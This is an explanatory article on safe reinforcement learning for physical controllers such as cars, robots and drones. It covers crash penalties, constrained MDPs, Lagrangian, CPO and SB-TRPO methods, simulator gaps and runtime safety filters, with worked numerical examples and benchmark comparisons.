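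In model-free reinforcement learning, the controller is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For the car, the network would take the distance p and the speed v and return a probability for each braking level. Training starts with random parameters. The program drives the car for some runs, records the rewards, and adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. It repeats this many thousands of times. The adjustment depends only on the recorded runs and the network's probabilities, so it doesn't use f. The method therefore works on systems nobody can model, but it provides no proof about them, because the recorded runs cover only some of the states.

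| | Designed from a model | Learned without a model |
|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | Dynamics f and a bound on w | A reward, and a simulator or machine for trials |
| What the method optimises | A cost, subject to constraints | Expected return |
| Where it meets danger | In the calculation | In the trials |
| What follows about the result | Safety, if the model is right | A record of performance in the runs so far |

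Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of learning-based controllers by what engineers can prove about the controller and the machine running together. They list the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something added to the method. Other families keep more of the designer's knowledge. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns an approximation of f, though mainly to reduce the number of trials. Engineers can also keep a conventional controller and let a program tune a few of its settings, and the result keeps the properties of the conventional design.

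### The price of a crash

Reinforcement learning usually discourages crashes by subtracting a penalty C from the reward when one happens. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point and ends in a crash on 1 per cent of attempts. Its expected value is 1 − 0.01C, so the best policy takes the shortcut unless C exceeds 100. As with the time-saving manoeuvre in the first section, the policy accepts a risk of crashing whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty.

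Published rewards have set this price remarkably low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

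The obvious remedy is a larger penalty, and in some settings a large enough one provably works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a threshold for systems in which every action has a certain outcome. Let the reward per step lie between r_min and r_max, let every unsafe state lead to failure within H steps, and let the reward after failure be −C at every step forever. The best policy then always avoids unsafe states if

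C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a car that is two seconds from an unavoidable crash needs C above 0.22. Because of discounting, a heavy ship that is 40 seconds from one needs C above about 55. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies the same question, asking when the solution of a penalised problem also solves the problem with a strict safety constraint.

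Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, extend this work to a popular type of algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. Near a cliff edge, a safe policy has few actions to choose from, so it gets little of the bonus. The best policy therefore keeps its distance from the edge, and a larger bonus moves it further away, which makes its route longer. They prove that when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the policy's most probable actions match those of the strictly constrained problem. In their experiments, these actions also stayed safe under more noise than in training. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and no random disturbance.

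Such results don't apply to a car that risks crashing on every trip. If each trip earns 10 points and the car crashes once in 100,000 trips even with the best driving, a crash penalty above a million points makes staying parked the best policy.

A much smaller penalty can have the same effect during training, when the car still drives badly. Suppose that a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 1,000, and the untrained car crashes on 30 per cent of its trips. Driving then scores −293 per trip on average, while parking scores 0. Driving scores higher than parking only once the crash rate falls below about 1 per cent. The car needs to practise driving to reach that rate, but each training update makes it drive less. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

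*Trajectory First* (2025) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot had to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty for collisions, an existing algorithm learned policies that never touched the button and earned returns near zero. A second method, which started training from movements that already earned high rewards, still solved the task under the same penalty. The failure therefore depended on where training started as well as on the penalty.

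Large penalties also make learning erratic. In a batch of 100 attempts at the shortcut, with its 1 per cent crash rate, there is about a 37 per cent chance of no crash, which makes the shortcut appear to be worth +1, and another 37 per cent chance of exactly one. A single crash brings the average to −1 with C = 200 and to −99 with C = 10,000, so the size of the adjustment depends mostly on whether the batch happens to contain a crash. *CSPO* (2026) lists noisier adjustments and excessive caution as drawbacks of penalty methods. *ROSARL* (2023) states that large penalties can also lengthen training, and looks for the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

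Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the desired result. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in place of fixed penalties throughout deep learning, proves this for a simple example. A similar case involves three driving policies. The cautious one never crashes and earns 0, the moderate one crashes on 1 per cent of trips and earns 4, and the fast one crashes on 2 per cent and earns 10. A designer who accepts a 1 per cent crash rate would choose the moderate policy. But it beats the cautious one only if the penalty per crash, C, is below 400, and beats the fast one only if C is above 600, so no penalty makes it the best choice. A car that chose between cautious and fast driving by coin toss would earn 5 on average at the same 1 per cent crash rate, but no fixed penalty makes that mixture the single best choice either. At C = 500 it ties with both the cautious and fast policies, and at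 any other value one of them scores higher.

### Learning about failure by failing

The designer of the car's brakes can calculate that 30 metres is too short a distance to stop from 20 m/s. A model-free program has no equation for this, so it can only learn it from runs in which the car goes too fast and hits the wall. It also has to explore, commonly by picking a random action with some small probability and otherwise the action that looks best.

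Random actions are especially dangerous at the edge of the maximal safe set Ω*, where only one action is safe. Suppose the car can accelerate, coast or brake fully, chooses ten times a second, and picks at random on 10 per cent of its choices. A third of the random picks are full braking, so on 6.7 per cent of its choices the car does something else. If it starts to brake at exactly 40 metres from 20 m/s, it must choose full braking 40 times in a row to stop in time. It will hit the wall on about 94 per cent of runs, even if the underlying policy is perfect.

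A controller that behaves safely may also become unsafe after further training, because its performance does not improve steadily. Schoellig and colleagues trained a program to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, and found that its performance varied widely during training and could temporarily get worse.

Researchers mostly avoid real crashes by learning from existing records or in a simulator.

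### States unlike the training data

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of records. Suppose the records come from careful drivers who, at 20 m/s, always start to brake at least 60 metres from a wall. The records don't include a car still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 45 metres from the wall, so the network must extrapolate to estimate what happens there. If the estimate is too optimistic, training favours the actions that lead to that state because they appear to save time, and the records contain no crashes that would correct the error.

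This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. It affects every kind of machine learning, but a controller can cause it by its own actions. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a controller that brakes slightly late puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar state, where its next choice is likely to be worse. These errors can build up until the car is in a state unlike any in training.

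With a conventional controller, an engineer could look for such errors by reading the rule, for example "Brake fully when p ≤ v²/10." A modest network for the same task, with two layers of 256 units, has about 67,000 parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them at what distance the car will brake. An engineer can still test the network on a fine grid of states and plot the results when there are only two input variables, but this is impractical with a drone's twelve, for the reason given in the previous section. Schoellig and colleagues mention robot controllers with billions of parameters, and list the opacity of modern networks as one obstacle to verifying them.

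### Simulators and machines

In a simulator, crashes do no damage and thousands of robots can train at once. But the controller learns to operate the simulated machine, which always differs from the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to many causes. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points. They rarely include the battery, although a motor's maximum torque falls with the battery's voltage, so a robot may lack full strength when a sudden movement requires it. Real gears also wear, and simulated people follow simple scripts.

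Training tends to make a simulator's errors more harmful, because a policy can earn a high score by exploiting them. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s², but worn pads give the real one only 4. A policy trained to save time learns to brake as late as it can without crashing in the simulator, which is 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The real car needs 50 metres and hits the wall at about 9 m/s. If the simulator had underestimated the brakes instead, the car would have stopped safely but taken longer.

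One remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies friction, masses and other properties from run to run so that the policy has to cope with all of them. The policy still maximises its average return, not its return in the worst case. If only one simulated car in 1,000 has brakes as weak as 4 m/s², the policy with the highest average return may crash that car. Schoellig and colleagues add that designers find it hard to predict how much performance they will lose by randomising.

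Another remedy is to measure the gap between simulation and reality and shrink it. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They ran the same commands on the robot and in simulation, then compared the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and actions. A search program adjusted eight simulator settings for joint friction and motor limits until the distributions matched more closely. After they retrained the controller in the corrected simulator, the robot's top sustained speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s. Some of the gap remained. The simulator did not include limits on the robot's power supply, and the real robot's legs swung forward more slowly than they did in simulation.

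### What learning does better

Spot's standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s, less than a third of the speed of the learned one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of learning, since a manufacturer has reasons besides engineering limits to keep a commercial robot slow. But under the learned controller, the robot also ran with all four feet off the ground at times. On plexiglass covered with soapy water, it recovered from slips and stayed upright even after a knee struck the ground.

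The task is hard for the methods of the previous section for several reasons. The network receives 48 numbers, including the position and speed of twelve joints, and updates its commands 50 times a second, while grid methods can handle only about six variables. Each footfall also changes the forces on the robot abruptly, and a slip changes them again. A designer would have to describe all these cases in equations simple enough to calculate with, whereas a learning program only needs a simulator that can reproduce them. Miller and colleagues trained their network in a simulator that varied the ground friction and the robot's weight and gave the robot random pushes.

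A designed controller can also fail if its model is wrong. The worn brake pads that crash the learned car would also crash a car with a proven controller if the proof assumed braking at 5 m/s². Schoellig and colleagues give a small example in which a vehicle crosses hilly ground under a speed limit. A program estimated the shape of the hills from data, and a model predictive controller used the estimate. When the controller treated the estimate as exact, the vehicle broke the speed limit. When it kept a margin of two standard deviations of the predicted speed, the violations stopped, but the vehicle performed its task less well. Adding data from a stretch of ground that the program had not sampled recovered some of the performance without new violations.

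The proven controller still has one advantage over the learned one. Its proof depends on an explicit assumption that the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, so a mechanic can test the brakes and take the car off the road if they fail. The learned controller depends on the same braking, but the mechanic can't tell from its parameters what to test.

### Safety during training and in use

Researchers use the term "safe reinforcement learning" for different aims. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) collects several definitions, including a widely used one that requires safety during learning "and/or" during deployment. Which of these is needed depends on where the policy is trained. A policy trained in a simulator can crash many times without hurting anyone, so only the finished policy has to be safe. But a robot that learns on a factory floor must be safe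 from its first movement, when its policy is at its worst.

Methods also differ in whether their constraints are hard or soft. A soft constraint typically takes the form

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where cₖ is the cost at step k, E is the average over runs and d is the budget. If a crash costs 1 and d is 0.01, a car that crashes on one trip in 100 satisfies the constraint. Some limits really are totals. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, where only the energy used over the whole trip matters. Distance to a wall is different, because only the worst moment counts.

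Control engineers use soft constraints too. If a gust pushes a drone slightly past its permitted height, no input can undo the violation, and a program that requires the constraint to hold finds no solution. Engineers often allow a violation ε and add a penalty for it to the objective. The form of the penalty affects how much violation remains. Suppose a car gains 1 point for every metre it stops beyond a line, and ε is that overshoot in metres. With a quadratic penalty of 10ε², the best overshoot is 5 centimetres, and a larger factor reduces it but never to zero. With a linear penalty of 2ε, the best overshoot is zero. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, where any local optimum is also a global one, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. Neural network training is not convex, so this result does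 not cover it.

The two distinctions are independent of each other, and a claim that a method is "safe" can mean any of four things:

| | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The car never hits the wall, even on its first run | The car hits the wall at most 50 times on average while it learns |
| In use | The finished controller never hits the wall | The finished controller hits the wall on at most 1 per cent of trips |

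A policy trained in a good simulator needs only the lower row of the table. A drone that learns to fly in a hall full of people needs both entries in the left-hand column, and a method that only keeps the average number of collisions low provides neither.

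## Can a limit on expected cost keep a learning agent safe?

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a soft constraint, a budget for the average total cost of a run. At each step the program receives two numbers, a reward r and a cost c, where c is zero unless something undesirable happens. It looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

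A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Designers can add further costs, each with its own budget.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the best policy for a CMDP often has to choose at random. In the previous section's example, cautious driving earned 0 and never led to a crash, while fast driving earned 10 but led to a crash on 2 per cent of trips. A budget of 0.01 crashes per trip makes a coin toss between the two the single best choice, which no fixed penalty could do.

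For a system with few states and known transition probabilities, standard software can quickly find the best policy within the cost limit by solving a linear program. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the problem is linear because the return and the total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Robots have continuous states and uncertain dynamics, so researchers train a neural network instead and look for ways to keep its cost within the limit.

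### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way is to put a price λ on cost and adjust it during training. The program tries to maximise a quantity called the Lagrangian, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

In each round, the program improves the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with r − λc in place of the reward. It then runs the new policy, estimates its cost and changes the price:

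λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The constant α sets how much the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

Updating λ can make the car alternate forever between fast and cautious driving. Fast driving scores higher as long as λ is below 500. If λ starts at 50 and α is 10,000, the car drives fast for five rounds, and λ rises by 100 each round until it reaches 550. Cautious driving then scores higher, so the crash rate drops to zero and λ falls back to 450. The car then drives fast for one round, which raises λ to 550 again.

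Averaged over the cycle, the crash rate is exactly 1 per cent and the return is 5, the best that the budget allows. The method's theory guarantees only this kind of average. Lu and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy produced in training and drawing one at random for each run. In practice people deploy the last policy, which here either never crashes or crashes twice as often as the budget allows, depending on when training stopped.

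A neural network usually changes more gradually than this car, but the cost still tends to swing above and below the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings using control engineering. The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, which makes its update an integral controller. It grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. λ is then too high, and the policy becomes overcautious. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls slowly until it is too low, and the cost rises again.

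Poor cost estimates add to the problem. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these estimates are rough early in training, and that the errors affect both the policy and the multiplier that weights cost against reward. Most policies also draw their actions from a single bell curve. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a bell curve that covers both routes is centred on the obstacle. Cheng and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model, which can represent several separate groups of good actions.

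### Damping the swings

In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel borrowed a remedy from industrial control, the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative). Let g = J_c − d be the current excess over the budget. The price becomes

λ = max(0, K_p·g + K_i·(sum of past g) + K_d·(latest change in g))

Suppose K_p and K_d are 0.1 and K_i is 0.01. The cost has just reached the limit, so g = 0, but the cost is still falling by 5 per round, and past violations add up to 200. The integral term would set the penalty weight at 2. The derivative term subtracts 0.5 because the cost is falling, which lowers the weight to 1.5 and reduces the overshoot. However, the three constants need careful tuning, and Zhang and colleagues report that settings that work on one task rarely transfer to another.

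The paper's own method keeps a running estimate of everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and the policy's own changes, and adjusts the penalty weight to cancel the effect. It also replaces the fixed budget d with a target that starts at the current cost and shrinks smoothly to d. For example, with a steady starting cost of 85, a budget of 25 and a tightening rate of 0.1 per round, the target is about 49 after 20 rounds and 27 after 50. The method therefore tolerates violations early in training to avoid larger swings later.

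Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simulated racing car that must reach a goal. With PPO, a popular learning algorithm, the plain Lagrangian method violated the limit 81 per cent of the time during training, the PID version 72 per cent and the new method 47 per cent. With another algorithm, TRPO, the figures were 64, 49 and 34 per cent. These are improvements, but a method that breaks its limit a third of the time is still unsuitable for training on a machine that must not fail. In a separate test of finished policies for a swimming robot, the new method with TRPO had a violation rate of 12 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for PID.

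Another approach starts the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a penalty that rises linearly above the budget and flattens out below it. Just below the budget, the policy gains almost as much from each unit of cost reduction as it does above the budget. Three units below, with the paper's parameter α set to 1, the gain per unit is only 5 per cent as large, so the penalty does little to make the policy more cautious.

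Lu and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers the last policy. They use the augmented Lagrangian, a classic optimisation method that adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, g. For the car, suppose this penalty is (β/2)g² with β = 10,000. At λ = 450 the best policy then drives fast on 75 per cent of trips instead of all of them, because the squared term penalises each further increase in the crash rate more than the last. This gives a crash rate of 1.5 per cent. The classic update then adds βg = 50 to λ, which brings it to 500. The best policy now drives fast on half of trips, chosen at random, so the crash rate equals the budget and λ stops changing.

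For problems with finitely many states and actions, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy's return is within any chosen error ε of the best, and that the policy violates the constraint by at most ε. Their bound on the number of policy updates grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. They prove a similar result for a simple family of policies with fewer parameters, but not for neural networks. In tests with neural networks, their method performed about as well as established ones.

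### Constrained Policy Optimization

With the Lagrangian method, an agent can exceed the cost limit for most of training even if its final policy meets it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit, or close to it. CPO became a standard baseline for later work.

CPO takes small steps because data from the current policy let it estimate the return and cost only of similar policies. It therefore considers only policies in a trust region, where the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ. This divergence measures how differently two policies choose their actions. Among the policies in this region whose estimated cost is within the budget, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated return. In effect, it calculates a new penalty weight λ at every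 step instead of carrying one over from the last.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the cost limit, for instance after a bad step. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows.

The estimates can be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

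ε is the largest change in expected future cost, from any starting state, when the new policy chooses the first action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

With the settings in their experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,630ε. When the car is at the edge of the maximal safe set Ω*, a single step of coasting makes a crash unavoidable. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the new policy coasts there 10 percentage points more often than the old one, ε is at least 0.1. The bound then permits an excess of 563 crashes per run, but a run can have at most one crash because it ends when the car crashes.

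The bound is also weak for costs that can recur. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200. With a budget of 10, the bound rules out any of these totals only if ε is below 0.034. Lowering γ to 0.99 reduces the permitted excess to 1,400ε and the largest possible total to 100, but ε must still be below 0.064. To reduce the excess to 1 when γ = 0.995 and ε = 1, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, thirty million times smaller than the value Achiam and colleagues used. They acknowledge that steps small enough for a strict guarantee would be too small in practice. The bound also holds only if some policy in the trust region meets the budget, so it does not cover recovery steps.

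In the experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization", CPO did much better than its bound suggests. Simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, had to run round a wide circle while staying inside a strip narrower than the circle. CPO kept the cost close to the budget in every task. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region often exceeded the budget or became too cautious. With the ant, its cost seemed to have settled within the budget until about the 350th training round, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Starting the Lagrangian method with a very high penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

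Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin. In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added this probability to the cost. The robot therefore incurred a cost for approaching the edge of the strip as well as for crossing it.

### What a budget permits

A policy that stays within its limit on expected cost may still be dangerous. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips may crash 100 times.

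A limit on discounted cost permits far more crashes than the same limit on undiscounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066 of a crash now. A car that crashes at step 500 of every trip has an expected cost of 0.0066, which is within a limit of 0.01. At ten steps a second, a car could crash on every trip and stay within that limit, as long as each crash came after the first 46 seconds.

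Without discounting, a budget below 1 limits the probability of failure if every violation adds at least 1 to a run's cost. The share of runs with a violation then cannot exceed the average cost, so a budget of 0.01 means violations in at most 1 per cent of runs. A budget above 1 does not limit this probability. With a budget of 25, every run could include a violation, or three quarters of the runs could have zero cost while the rest have a cost of 100 each.

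Experiments on the field's main benchmark usually use a cost budget of 25. OpenAI introduced the benchmark as Safety Gym in 2019, and Jiaming Ji and colleagues have since maintained and extended it as Safety Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot uses distance sensors to find its way around hazards. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and move forwards or backwards, while Car must coordinate two driven wheels. In the Goal task the robot has to reach a marked spot, in Push it has to move a box to one, and in Circle it earns reward for driving round a circle without leaving a permitted zone. Other tasks impose a speed limit on robots that hop or swim.

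The cost signal records violations such as touching a hazard, knocking objects out of place, leaving the permitted zone or exceeding the speed limit. In Goal and Push, touching a hazard adds 1 to the cost, while missing it by a millimetre adds nothing. A robot that touches hazards 25 times in every run therefore meets the usual cost limit.

### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit on expected cost should be zero when a violation would be catastrophic. Costs are never negative, so expected cost can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. This also holds with discounting, which shrinks the cost of a late violation but never to zero. In theory, a limit of zero therefore turns the soft constraint into a hard one.

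Wagner and colleagues also object that researchers often choose a positive budget so that the algorithm learns well, when the budget should describe what the designer will accept. The level of violations needed for learning ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks. It also depends on the algorithm and the size of the network, which have nothing to do with how much harm is acceptable.

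They tested four existing algorithms with a budget of 15 instead of zero. On the swimming task, CPO completed 99 per cent of runs without a violation under the zero budget, but only 0.1 per cent under the budget of 15. The other three algorithms also fell below 1 per cent. The algorithms still met the constraint, because a swimmer that breaks the speed limit a few times in every run is within its budget.

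But existing algorithms work poorly with a budget of zero. In the Lagrangian method, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for cost, can never fall because the cost is never below zero. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the policy stays overcautious.

CPO has a different problem, which is that it can get stuck taking recovery steps and never learn the best policy. Wagner and colleagues show this with a small example in which a robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action earns a reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the rewarding action, at zero cost. The untrained robot makes both choices by coin toss, so it incurs the cost on a quarter of its runs. The trust region lets CPO make the harmful action less and less likely but never impossible, so the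 cost never reaches zero and CPO takes recovery steps forever. A recovery step never makes the robot more likely to enter, because entering more often would raise the cost. The robot therefore enters on at most half of its runs, and its return never exceeds half the maximum.

Their algorithm, SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation), requires less progress on safety in each step. It calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that achieve at least a fraction β of that reduction. With β = 1, the rule matches CPO, apart from how it breaks ties during recovery. With β below 1, the robot can enter the room more often as long as it also becomes sufficiently less likely to take the harmful action.

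In practice, SB-TRPO calculates two changes to the network, one that most improves the reward and one that most reduces the cost, and blends them. Suppose the reward change would raise the cost by 2 and the cost change would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower the cost by 0.75 × 4 = 3. If the cost change has weight μ and the reward change has weight 1 − μ, then 2(1 − μ) − 4μ = −3, so μ = 5/6.

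Wagner and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of this rule converges to the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, to the highest return available at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the cost falls at each update, and the return falls only if the reward and cost changes conflict.

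SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the versions of the navigation tasks with the most hazards. All the algorithms trained for 20 million steps, with a budget of zero for every algorithm except SB-TRPO, which has no budget. The table gives the share of runs without any violation on three of the tasks. The last column is the average return on Point Goal when every run with a violation counts as zero. This average can be negative because the robot loses points for moving away from the goal.

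| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Car Circle, safe runs | Swimmer, safe runs | Point Goal, safe runs | Point Goal, safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | Partial cost reduction at each step | 99% | 98% | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable price | 86% | 57% | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable price | 81% | 33% | 79% | 0.1 |
| RCPO | Adjustable price | 90% | 67% | 85% | 0.0 |
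| CPPO-PID | Price set by a PID controller | 91% | 95% | 81% | −1.8 |
| CPO | Trust region and recovery steps | 99% | 99% | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | Trust region limited to safe policies, recovery steps | 97% | 97% | 88% | −2.2 |
| PCPO | Improve the reward, then correct the cost | 89% | 13% | 81% | −1.3 |
| CUP | Improve the reward, then correct the cost | 75% | 90% | 15% | 0.9 |
| FOCOPS | Find an ideal policy, then fit the network to it | 96% | 88% | 34% | 2.2 |
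| P3O | Penalty for exceeding the budget | 94% | 88% | 64% | 0.0 |

On Point Goal, no algorithm was both safe and useful. The safest, C-TRPO, still had a violation in 12 per cent of its runs and did worse at the task than a robot standing still would have. SB-TRPO made real progress towards the goal but violated the constraint in about a third of its runs. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made SB-TRPO safer but lowered its return almost in proportion, so tuning β did not remove the trade-off between safety and return.

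Videos of the trained robots explain some of these numbers. On Car Circle, CPO's car drove back and forth near the centre, where it was unlikely to leave the permitted zone but earned little reward. SB-TRPO's car drove round the circle and stayed inside the zone.

The comparison has weaknesses. The other algorithms ran with settings intended for positive budgets, while Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying several values. Results also varied widely between training runs. PPO-Lagrangian's 57 per cent on the swimming task, for example, has a standard deviation of 42 points. But the main finding does not depend on which algorithm did best, since none came close to zero violations on the harder tasks.

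Wagner and colleagues blame this partly on the sparse cost signal, which doesn't register near misses. A safety value function would, because it measures how close the system will come to failure. They recommend adding further safeguards to SB-TRPO when the robot is in use. They also assume training in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm, so even a perfect result would not make the method safe to train on a real machine.

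### Limits on each step and on the worst runs

Other methods limit the cost at every step instead of the total. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) review them in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Letting go too early once is a failure, even if every earlier step was safe.

One of these methods replaces the single penalty weight λ with a neural network that sets a separate weight for each state. A dangerous state can then have a high weight without making the policy overly cautious elsewhere. The method has no formal guarantee, and it is designed to be safe only once training has converged. Methods with guarantees during training generally require some knowledge of the system, such as its equations, a simulator that can test each action, or a limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour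 changes from one state to the next.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to do without such knowledge. They limit the highest cost at any step of a run. They rewrite this maximum as a sum of increases over the highest cost so far, because the usual algorithms work with sums. If the costs in a run are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 7. The policy receives the highest cost so far as an extra state variable.

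They then require that the mean of this maximum plus k times its variance stay below the limit. By a standard inequality, the probability that the maximum exceeds that sum is at most 1/(1 + k²V), where V is the variance. If the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and k is 3, the sum is 5, and at least 90 per cent of runs stay at or below it. For 99 per cent, k must be about 10, which raises the sum to about 12. The inequality holds for any distribution, so for most of them it greatly overstates the risk. With a bell curve, about 99.9 per cent of runs would stay below 5. The program also has to estimate the mean and variance from a limited number of runs, which may not include the rare ones that matter most.

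A related approach limits the average cost of the worst runs, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. Suppose 90 of 100 runs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average over all runs is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but the average over the worst tenth is 100, which exceeds it.

A limit on the average cost of the worst trips helps when some failures are much worse than others, but adds nothing to a limit on expected cost when every failure is equally bad. If a crash has a cost of 1 and happens on 1 per cent of trips, the worst tenth of trips have an average cost of 0.1. Limiting that average to 0.1 is therefore the same requirement as limiting the average over all trips to 0.01.

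### Harms that can be traded

A limit on the total is what the designer wants for costs that add up over a run, such as wear on a gearbox or the electric car's energy use in the previous section. Lu and colleagues mention a wireless network whose controller sends as much data as it can within an energy budget. Using more power in one minute does no harm if the network uses less in the next, and a limit on every step would only prevent such useful trade-offs. Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for costs of this kind.

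Training with a budget also requires no model of the system. The designer only has to recognise a violation when it happens and decide how much is acceptable. Achiam and colleagues trained a humanoid with 102 state variables this way, far too many for the grid methods that compute Ω*. It is also easier to choose a budget of 10 units of wear per day than to find the penalty that would keep wear at that level. With the ant, a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to huge violations, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

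Even the budget for crashes may have to be above zero, because if any road might be icy, a car can rule out a crash only by staying parked. Somebody then has to decide what crash rate is acceptable, and a budget without discounting can express that rate.

A small limit on expected cost is hard to enforce because the program can learn about the cost only from violations that occur. In the humanoid experiment, each update used 50,000 steps in runs of up to 1,000 steps, or about 50 full-length runs. A policy that crashes on 1 per cent of runs would have no crashes in 61 per cent of such batches. If the limit were 0.001 crashes per run, the Lagrangian method would lower the penalty on crashes after each of those batches, even though the policy crashed ten times as often as the limit allowed. Most of the other batches would contain one or two crashes, and the method would then raise the penalty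 sharply. A program can keep gearbox wear close to a limit because wear occurs in every run, but a program that must crash on fewer than one in a thousand trips has to cause some crashes to find out how often they happen.

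## How does a safety filter override a learned controller?

A learning program that has only a cost budget learns which actions cause crashes by taking them. Engineers who have a model of the system can instead use a safety filter, which checks each action at runtime before the machine carries it out. The learned controller proposes an input, u_des, and the filter passes it on if it is safe and changes it if it would take the system out of the safe set.

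A safety filter has already saved at least one life. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The program did not need a model of what the pilot was doing, and a filter can likewise override a neural network without a model of what the network is doing.

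### Monitor, intervention and fallback

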